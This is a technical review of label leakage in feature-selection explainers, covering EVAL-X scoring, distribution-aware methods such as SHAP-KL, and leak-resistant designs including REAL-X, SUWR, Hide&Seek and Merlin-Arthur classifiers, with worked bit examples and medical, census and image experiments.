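The lemma of Jethani and colleagues says that for some class-dependent methods and some data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x_{S(x,y)})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

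where $S(x,y)$ is the set of top-ranked features for input $x$ and true label $y$. Their proof uses one feature that varies and one that is always 1/2. The explainer shows the varying feature when it supports the true label and the constant one when it doesn't. The constant is uninformative, but showing it in place of unfavourable evidence raises the label's probability to one half. No input scores worse with one feature than with two, and the average rises from about −0.650 to −0.550.

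A second lemma rules this out for any selection that depends only on $x$. Selecting features is then just a way of processing the input, and processing can't add information about the label. The ceiling on EVAL-X scores from the previous section therefore holds only for explainers that don't receive the label. Whether a class-dependent method respects it depends on how the user picks the class:

- **The true label** leaks directly. Researchers can cause this by explaining a test set with its recorded labels.
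- **A chosen label** is harmless in this respect if it is the same for every input, because it then carries no information about any single case. If a hospital asks for evidence of death for patients who died and evidence of survival for the rest, it is supplying the true label.
- **The predicted label** removes the direct leak. The model computes it from $x$, so it gives the explainer nothing that the input didn't already contain.

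### Overconfidence in the predicted label

The explainer is usually told to explain the predicted label. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the score as the model's output for the class it predicts on the original input, and keeps that class fixed for every masked version. This prevents the direct leak, but the selected features can still make the prediction look better supported than it is.

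Jethani and colleagues prove this with a three-label model that always predicts the same label. For one input, the model assigns that label a probability of 50%, but the single feature the explainer shows makes the label appear 90% likely.

This result is weak on its own, because almost any selection makes some inputs look too certain. In the two-bit example, the correct probability of label 1 is 0.5 whenever the bits differ. An explainer that always shows the first bit gives 0.7 when the bits are 1 and 0, and 0.3 when they are 0 and 1, so its errors cancel. Now suppose the model breaks ties in favour of label 1, and a second explainer shows a bit that supports the predicted label. Whenever the bits differ, it shows the 1, so the error always favours the prediction. Both explainers have an average score of −0.611, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The second explainer also encodes, since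 it shows a 0 only when both bits are 0.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a similar effect in a photograph of a washbasin. ResNet50's confidence was 0.6 on the full image but 0.757 on a subset of its pixels chosen to be sufficient and necessary for the class. They then added pixels until the confidence fell back to 0.6, which took 82% of the image. On average, their method needed about 4% of an image to obtain the original class and about 53% to match the original confidence. They set removed pixels to zero and used the original model, so some of the extra confidence may come from the blank areas.

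Tracking one class also misses changes in the others. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that removing pixels may barely change the predicted class's score while raising another class's score above it. To catch such changes, it proposes the minimal deletion set, which Møller and colleagues also measured for Ra-NEM.

### Explaining the whole distribution

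Jethani and colleagues recommend *distribution-aware* methods, which prefer features that keep the probabilities of all labels close to their values for the full input. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. A set of features $S$ has the value

$$v_x(S) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_S)}$$

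where the probabilities come from a predictor trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X. This value can never exceed zero, even for a single input, so an explanation loses by making a label look too likely as well as by making it look too unlikely. If we treat the washbasin photograph as a choice between "washbasin" and everything else, the rise from 0.6 to 0.757 costs about 0.06 nats.

Their method SHAP-KL turns these values into Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $v_x$ when that feature joins the set, over all possible orders of the features. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output the same scores in one pass. REAL-X also counts as distribution-aware, and it encoded in the tests by Puli and colleagues. A distribution-aware method can therefore avoid this leak and still hide a control-flow feature.

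*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) also explains all the class probabilities together, instead of comparing each class in turn with the rest.

### Experiments on medical data

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with these three. The test sets were 2,163 electrocardiograms, for detecting a heart-conduction fault; 2,500 retinal photographs, for grading diabetic eye disease; and 584 discharge summaries, for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. For each method, they drew an insertion curve from the log-probability that a random-mask predictor gave to the true label.

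When the class-dependent methods received the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of the input than with the full input, on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the full-input score, but FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal photographs, and SHAP-KL did so on the summaries.

Neither of those methods receives the label, so their excess must come from errors in the predictor or from chance in a finite test set. Jethani and colleagues use its size to gauge the predictor's errors. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score by more, so the researchers conclude that leakage was the main cause of that larger excess. This is reasonable but not decisive, because different methods select different subsets and the predictor may be worse on some than on others. An honest subset also normally scores lower than the full input, so part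 of any error that raises its score stays hidden.

The retinal predictor also appears to have trained on data with a different mix of grades from the test set. About 73.5% of the photographs in the whole collection were normal, but the researchers gave each of the five grades an equal share of the test set. If the predictor did train on the unbalanced collection, its probabilities were wrong for the test set, and the ceiling may not hold there.

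The strongest evidence is a comparison of SHAP-KL and SHAP-S on CIFAR-10. Both compute Shapley values with a random-mask predictor, but SHAP-S uses the probability of one class as the value. When that class was the true label, SHAP-S's score rose above the full-input score, while SHAP-KL's did not.

The researchers also ran the class-dependent methods with the predicted label. These are the average log-probabilities over all subset sizes for most of the methods, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked copies of the input, and FastSHAP, a trained network that approximates SHAP-S:

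| Method | Explains | ECGs | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | All labels | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | All labels | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | All labels | −0.068 | −1.879 | |
| SHAP-S | Predicted label | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | Predicted label | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | Predicted label | −0.069 | −1.988 | |
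| Integrated Gradients | Predicted label | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | Predicted label | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

The distribution-aware methods have the best score on the first two datasets, but REAL-X's lead over Grad-CAM on the ECGs is well within the margin of error. The gap on CIFAR-10 is much larger, with scores of −1.008 for SHAP-KL and −1.461 for SHAP-S. On the summaries, LIME and SHAP-S are slightly ahead. In theory, the best possible method for this score is distribution-aware, but none of the three distribution-aware methods optimizes the score directly.

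### When a subset scores above the full input

The two lemmas give a simple check. The same random-mask predictor scores the subsets and the full inputs on the same test cases, by the log-probability it assigns to the true label. If the subsets score higher on average by more than sampling error, either the explainer had access to the label or the predictor's probabilities are wrong.

To find the source of the excess score, we can run the explainer again with labels drawn at random from the model's output for each input, and score the new selections against the true labels as before. A drawn label carries no information about the true label beyond what the input provides, so if the excess disappears, it came from leakage. If it remains, it came from the predictor. In the two-bit example, using drawn labels lowers the score from −0.399 to −0.611.

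The second run is worth doing even when the first shows no excess. A short explanation normally loses some evidence, and leaked information can offset part of that loss without raising the score above the ceiling. For example, the two-bit explainer could use the true label for up to 48% of the inputs whose bits differ, choose at random for the rest, and still score no higher than the full input.

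The check doesn't apply to ordinary insertion curves, which track the probability of the predicted class. A legitimate subset can raise that probability above its original value, as the washbasin pixels did. Such a rise indicates that the subset overstates the model's confidence.

### What remains of class-specific explanations

People who want an explanation often have a particular class in mind. Someone refused a loan wants to know what counted against approval. Kelly and Chockler describe contrastive explanations as answers to "why did this happen, and not that?" *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out more generally that Shapley values answer a different question depending on the value function chosen.

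A distribution-aware method can miss what such a person wants to know. When the two bits are 1 and 0, SHAP-KL gives both a score of zero. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) proves that scores of this kind add up to the divergence between the prediction and the overall label frequencies, and here the prediction is 50%, the same as with no input. Shapley values for the probability of label 1 are +0.2 for the first bit and −0.2 for the second, which correctly shows that the two pieces of evidence cancel out. But someone who keeps only the top-ranked bit loses the evidence against label 1. A class-specific explanation is therefore much safer if it includes the evidence both for and against the class.

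Jethani and colleagues accept that class-dependent methods are useful when the class is the same for every input, such as finding which parts of molecules help stop bacterial growth. They leave open how to evaluate such explanations. For other uses, they advise readers to consult the explanations for every class, but concede this may be an unrealistic burden.

With two classes, an explainer that is told which label to explain can be discouraged from signalling it with irrelevant words. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, extract separate passages for each verdict on a review, because a single selection mixes the pros with the cons. For each verdict, one generator selects words from reviews that have that label, another selects words from reviews that don't, and a third network tries to tell the two selections apart. Commas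 don't help the first generator, because the second can select them too. The first generator does best by selecting words that are much more common in reviews with its label. Training requires the true labels, but afterwards a user can request the passages for either verdict on a new review without knowing which verdict is correct.

Even the true label can legitimately be used to diagnose mistakes. In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 400 bird photographs that a classifier had got wrong, gave their explainer the correct species, and searched for regions that raised that species' probability. The highest probability found for each photograph averaged 0.524, compared with 0.249 for HSIC-Attribution, an earlier method. The correct species can't have a probability above 0.5 in a misclassified photograph, so on average these regions must have scored higher than the whole image.

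That excess is expected here and doesn't measure how well the classifier recognizes birds. The researchers infer from the result that the part of the image left out, such as a dark background, caused the error. But a search like this might find support for other species too, so an experimenter should also run it for a few that are plainly wrong. If the background caused the error, replacing it in the full photograph should correct the prediction.

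## Building an explainer that cannot encode the label

L2X and INVASE can encode the label in their choice of features because the selector processes the whole input before choosing, and the predictor learns to infer the label from the choice. A designer can try to stop the predictor from learning this, or stop the selector from basing its choice on features that it then hides.

### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

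Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X in 2021, together with EVAL-X. It has a selector and a predictor, as INVASE does, but trains them on different masks:

1. Take a batch of labelled inputs and draw two masks for each. One keeps every feature with probability one half, and the other comes from the selector.
2. Give the predictor the randomly masked inputs, and adjust it to make the correct labels more probable.
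3. Give the predictor the inputs masked by the selector, and adjust only the selector, so that the correct labels become more probable and the masks smaller.

The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn a code like L2X's single pixel.

Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and the same kind of gradients but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. Comparing the two shows the effect of the random masks:

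| Measure | REAL-X | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST digits, own predictor | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy on the same selections under EVAL-X | 86.7% | 56.9% |
| How often it selected the control-flow feature, in three synthetic tests | 100%, 100%, 100% | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% |
| Share of selected features that were irrelevant, same tests | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |
| Average rank from two radiologists on 50 chest X-rays (1 is best) | 1.08 | 2.29 |

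Random masks made a large difference on every measure except accuracy with the method's own predictor and the share of irrelevant features, which rose. The radiologists ranked REAL-X first or tied for first on nearly every X-ray.

REAL-X's accuracy on the digits still fell by about 7 points when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. Both networks train on random masks to estimate the same probabilities, so the accuracies would be equal if both estimates were right. The selector trained against only REAL-X's predictor and probably learned to exploit some of that predictor's errors.

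Those errors are hard to avoid. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a constant fills the gaps, the ideal predictor has sudden jumps that a neural network approximates poorly. In theory, the constant should be a value that no real feature takes, so the predictor can recognize a gap. In the paper's synthetic test, however, constants far outside the normal range of the data made the selections and predictions much worse.

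The larger gap in REAL-X is that its selector still processes the whole input. In the three-bit example, the label copies $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, and the copy is correct 90% of the time. With a predictor trained on random masks, showing $c$ as well as the copied bit raises the score from −0.441 to −0.325, a gain of 0.116 nats. If the penalty per feature exceeds this gain, REAL-X does better by hiding $c$, even though $c$ still determines which bit it shows.

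Puli and colleagues found this in practice. When they let REAL-X select only one of the four patches in their pictures of dogs and cats, it matched their marginal encoding on the whole dataset, showing only the photograph that determined the label and never the colour. On simulated data with a limit of one feature, it matched the encoding on at least 80% of inputs.

This doesn't contradict the perfect recovery in the table. For the synthetic tests, Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, and it was low enough for REAL-X to include the control-flow feature. REAL-X includes such a feature when its benefit exceeds the penalty, but its design doesn't require it to do so otherwise.

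### SUWR: choosing from what is already visible

Oosterhuis and colleagues restrict the selector instead. They distinguish two kinds of leakage. With *label leakage*, knowing which features the selector chose changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already has the selected values. This is essentially what Puli and colleagues call encoding. With *feature leakage*, knowing the choice changes the probabilities of the hidden values. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both exactly when, for every selection $S$ it can make,

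$$p(S\mid x_S)=p(S\mid x,\,y)$$

The probability of showing a set of features must depend only on the values in that set. A selector leaks if it gives the same selection different probabilities for two inputs that agree on the shown values. The selector for patients with chest pain leaks in this way. If we change a patient's troponin from abnormal to normal but keep the heart image the same, the selector shows the chest X-ray instead of the heart image.

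Their method is called SUWR, for "sequential unmasking without reversion". To explain an input, it follows these steps:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Compute a probability of stopping from the values revealed so far, and draw at random whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, use the same revealed values to compute probabilities for what to reveal next. Draw one or more features and reveal them.
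4. Repeat until the process stops or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The predictor then predicts the label from the revealed values.

Suppose that the revealed set grows from $S_0$, which is empty, through $S_1$, $S_2$ and so on to $S_k=S$. The probability of this path is

$$\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{k-1}\big(1-\text{stop}_t(x_{S_t})\big)\;\text{select}_t\big(S_{t+1}\mid x_{S_t}\big)\Big]\;\text{stop}_k(x_S)$$

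Every earlier set is part of $S$, so each factor depends only on values in $S$. The total probability of selecting $S$ is the sum over all paths that end at $S$, so it also depends only on those values. Without the rule against hiding a feature again, a selector could reveal $c$, use it to choose between $a$ and $b$, and then remove it from the explanation.

SUWR can safely train its selector and predictor together because, although the predictor can detect which features are missing, their absence adds no information beyond the revealed values.

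The drawback is that SUWR has to select the first feature without access to any of the input. In the three-bit example, it can reveal $c$ and then whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters for that input, which gives the maximum score of −0.325. If it can reveal only one bit, it has to use the same selection probabilities for every input, and its best option is to always reveal $a$ or always reveal $b$, for a score of −0.611. REAL-X can reach −0.441 under the same limit, and the difference of 0.17 comes entirely from leakage.

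SUWR does not cover every leak-free selector, even when all combinations of feature values can occur, contrary to a conjecture by Oosterhuis and colleagues. In one counterexample, three bits are arranged in a circle. If they are all equal, the selector shows all three. Otherwise, going around the circle, there is exactly one place where a 0 comes directly before a 1, and the selector shows those two bits. Whether it shows a given pair depends only on that pair's values, so the selector satisfies the condition. But SUWR can't reproduce it, because each bit stays hidden for some inputs and so there is no bit that SUWR could safely reveal first.

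In their puzzle with ten bits, SUWR came close to the lowest error possible without leakage and never went below it. REAL-X did go below it, as L2X and INVASE had. They also ran SUWR on the synthetic data with a control-flow feature, which it selected for every input. The table gives the AUROC on new data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Features used by the two formulas | No selection | REAL-X | SUWR | Given exactly the relevant features |
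|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 0.558 | 0.748 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 0.662 | 0.774 | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 0.692 | 0.842 | 0.896 | 0.902 |

SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features on each dataset. On the first dataset, 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit the training data. Another plausible reason for REAL-X's higher rate is that its predictor has to handle every possible mask, while SUWR's trains on the masks it will receive.

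On small pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches of 3 by 3 pixels than a concrete autoencoder was with ten. The autoencoder is a useful comparison because it shows the same patches for every picture, so it can't encode the label either. On handwritten digits, the two methods performed almost equally well once they used more than 30 pixels. REAL-X did worse than both on both datasets.

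SUWR correctly classified one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which was blank. A drawback of SUWR is that it can't hide a patch again after revealing it, so its explanation includes every place it searched, such as the blank patch, as well as the evidence it found. In a large photograph where the object could be anywhere, the search might be long, and each round requires another run of the selector. Oosterhuis and colleagues leave scaling the method to such data for future work.

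### Hide&Seek: filling the gaps with plausible values

Ellinson and colleagues published Hide&Seek in 2026. It keeps joint training but tries to make the mask unreadable. One network, called Hide, gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1. A second, called Seek, predicts the label from the blended input

$$z_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\hat x_i$$

where $\hat x_i$ is a random draw of feature $i$. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks learn to predict well before they have to use few features.

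If zeros fill the gaps, Seek can easily learn what a missing temperature means. A temperature from another day is much harder to detect as a replacement, but 30°C next to strong sales of hot chocolate could still look suspicious. To prevent this, the replacement should come from the *conditional* distribution, $p(x_{\text{hidden}}\mid x_S)$, which covers only the values that plausibly go with the shown ones. For any fixed set of shown features, the completed inputs then have exactly the same distribution as real inputs, so no predictor could distinguish the replacements from real values.

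Conditional draws require a model of how all the features vary together, which is difficult to build. Ellinson and colleagues therefore use *marginal* draws. They shuffle each column of the training data separately, so each replacement is a realistic value for its own feature but is chosen independently of the others. To detect a replacement, Seek would have to learn which combinations of values are unusual, which they argue is much harder than recognizing a fixed value.

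Senetaire and colleagues had already used joint training with random replacements in 2023, drawing the replacements from models that approximate the conditional distribution. In one test, they placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and used the digit as the label, so any pixel selected from the clothing was an error. When methods selected about 10% of the pixels, random replacements led to fewer errors than either joint training with constant replacements or REAL-X's scheme. On photographs of smiling faces, though, random replacements did about as well as a constant.

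Ellinson and colleagues tested whether Hide&Seek selects *switch features*, a slightly broader category than control-flow features. A switch feature affects the label only through the range its value falls in, such as whether a temperature is above 25°C. On the three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, they measured how often each method selected that feature. The median over 20 runs was 100% for Hide&Seek and REAL-X, about 58% for L2X and about 51% for INVASE. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and run, while REAL-X took 76 seconds.

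Marginal draws should be easiest to detect when features are strongly correlated, so the researchers repeated the test with correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features. Hide&Seek still selected the switch feature at least 99.4% of the time on average, although each setting was run only once. They also tried knockoffs, artificial features designed to imitate the relationships among the real ones. These did no better than marginal draws, and on one dataset the share of relevant features that were found fell from 98% to 89%.

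Hide&Seek performed less well on real columns from a credit card dataset, with artificial labels and the customer's age as the switch feature. Between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, although its overall selection score was still higher than those of INVASE and REAL-X.

The continuous mask introduces another weakness. Hide&Seek reports a feature as important if its mask value is above 0.5. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as hidden, yet 40% of its real value goes into the blend that Seek receives. The argument for conditional draws covers only masks of zeros and ones.

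### Two meanings of leakage

Ellinson et al. list REAL-X as free of information leakage, while Oosterhuis et al. and Puli et al. show that its selections depend on features it hides. Both findings are correct because they concern different problems.

Ellinson and colleagues define leakage as a predictor learning to use the pattern of missing features as extra information. REAL-X prevents this by training its predictor on random patterns, which contain nothing for it to learn. Oosterhuis and colleagues say a selection leaks if its probability depends on any hidden value, regardless of how the predictor uses the selection. REAL-X doesn't prevent this second kind of leakage.

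Puli and colleagues' standard lies between these. Suppose a selector shows $a$ or $b$ depending on a fourth bit that is unrelated to everything else. Its choice reveals the fourth bit, which counts as feature leakage, but it isn't encoding because the choice gives no information about the label.

Hide&Seek also doesn't guarantee the stricter condition, because Hide processes the whole input before choosing. Even perfect conditional draws wouldn't change this. For example, an input could include a bit that is independent of the label, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. The selector computes the label from the other features, shows the bit when it equals the label, and hides everything otherwise. When the bit is hidden, a random draw replaces it and matches the label half the time. The bit the predictor receives therefore matches the label 75% of the time, up from 50% for the original bit.

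The features in this example are independent, so the completed inputs have the same distribution as real ones, and the predictor can't distinguish replaced values from real ones. It can still use an irrelevant bit to predict the label, because the selector has made that bit predictive by choosing when to show it. The guarantee for conditional draws doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the set of shown features is fixed. Ellinson and colleagues make the same point about knockoffs, whose guarantee also fails when the selection depends on the data.

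This code is much weaker than L2X's single pixel. It scores −0.562, compared with −0.693 for guessing. If one real feature determines the label, showing that feature is better at any sensible penalty. But if the real evidence takes 50 features, the code scores better than showing all of them or none of them whenever the penalty per feature is between about 0.011 and 0.26.

We can compare the methods on the three-bit example with a limit of one bit. The encoding selector shows the bit that the label copies and hides $c$:

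| How the predictor trains | Encoding selector | Always show $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with a mask token (INVASE's problem) | −0.325 | −0.611 |
| On random masks (REAL-X) | −0.441 | −0.611 |
| Jointly, with random draws for hidden bits (Hide&Seek) | −0.509 | −0.611 |

With random draws, the predictor receives three plausible bits and can't distinguish whether the first or the second is real. When those two agree, it can predict the label with 90% accuracy, and when they differ, it does no better than chance. This lowers the score for encoding, but encoding still scores higher than the best leak-free choice. SUWR has no row because it can't make the encoding choice.

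The switch-feature results are still good evidence about what Hide&Seek does under easy conditions. If it always shows the switch feature along with exactly the features the current formula uses, its choice depends only on a value it shows, which satisfies the stricter condition. However, the penalty in those tests was at most about 0.027 per feature, so including the switch feature added little to the total penalty. A more demanding test would limit Hide&Seek to fewer features than it needs, as Puli and colleagues did with REAL-X.

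An experimenter can also check the stricter condition directly for any selector by keeping the selected values, replacing the hidden ones with plausible alternatives, and running the selector again. If the selection changes more often than it does across repeated runs on the same input, it depends on the hidden values. That dependence may be harmless, so the next step is to check whether the label also tends to differ when the selection changes.

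### Merlin-Arthur classifiers: adding a hostile selector

A designer can also leave the selector unrestricted and train an opponent against it so that encoding the label doesn't help. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this with three parts, named after a protocol from complexity theory. Arthur is a classifier that receives a few features of an input. Merlin and Morgana are selectors. Merlin picks features to make Arthur output the correct label, and Morgana picks features to make it output a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which selector picked the features, and Arthur can also output "don't know".

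Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur would learn the code. But Morgana could then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". Training penalizes that mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show something that appears only in pictures of one class.

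Two error rates measure how well this works, each calculated separately for the two classes, with the higher value used. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to output the wrong class. Both are easy to measure on test data.

The guarantee concerns *precision*. Take the values that Merlin shows for one input, find all inputs that contain the same values, and compute the share that belong to the same class. Precision is the average of this share. It ignores why Merlin chose those features, so a code can't raise it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

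$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+r\,\epsilon_s/B}\qquad\text{with } r=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

where $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. If both errors are 5%, the classes are equally common and $r=1$, precision is at least 90%. If $r=10$, the bound falls to about 60%, not much better than the 50% of a useless feature.

The result rests on several assumptions:

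- There are only two classes, and the input determines the class. The training procedure works with more classes, but the proof doesn't cover them.
- Morgana is good enough at finding the features that Merlin uses. The number $\alpha$ compares their success rates on inputs that contain such features.
- The data have a low *asymmetric feature correlation*, $\kappa$. This is high when a group of features is spread over many inputs in one class but packed into a few inputs in the other.

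An example from Wäldchen and colleagues shows why $\kappa$ matters. One class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish each, plus one picture with all six fruits. In this dataset, $\kappa$ is 6. Arthur can treat any fruit as a sign of the first class and any fish as a sign of the second. This is right for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two, so both error rates are only 1 in 7. But every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so precision is 50% and a single feature gives no information about the class.

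Nobody can currently confirm that a realistic dataset has a small $\kappa$. The known upper bound on $\kappa$ is the number of features that one input contains, which is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if a dataset contains a group of features that makes $\kappa$ large, Merlin would have difficulty finding it.

In a test on census data, the classifier was trained to accept only men, and Merlin, who could show only one feature, was penalized for showing a person's sex. When training ignored Morgana, Merlin hid the person's sex but encoded it in the choice of feature, showing education for men and working hours for women. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the person's sex again despite the penalty. A much larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the classifier could no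 longer reliably tell men from women.

This test excludes marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. If those columns were present, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. Morgana wouldn't prevent this, because such features really are informative.

On pairs of MNIST digits, such as 2 and 4, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ do not weaken it. The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks and well below it for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits when it received few pixels. The agreement for large masks is less impressive than it looks, because a large enough set of exact pixel values may occur in only one image, and its precision is then 100% whatever the pixels show.

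Morgana also discourages hiding a control-flow feature. Suppose the label in the three-bit example always equals the copied bit, and Merlin shows only that bit. Whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, Morgana can show the other one and produce the wrong label, so the soundness error is 50%. If Merlin also shows $c$, Morgana can't do this. Merlin may still use hidden features to decide what to show, so the method doesn't meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. But if precision reaches 100%, the shown values already determine the label, so the choice of features can't add any information about it.

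Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check a company's hiring classifier by training a separate Morgana against it. The auditor's Morgana would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin, because a weaker one would miss features that Merlin exploits, and the classifier would appear sound when it isn't.
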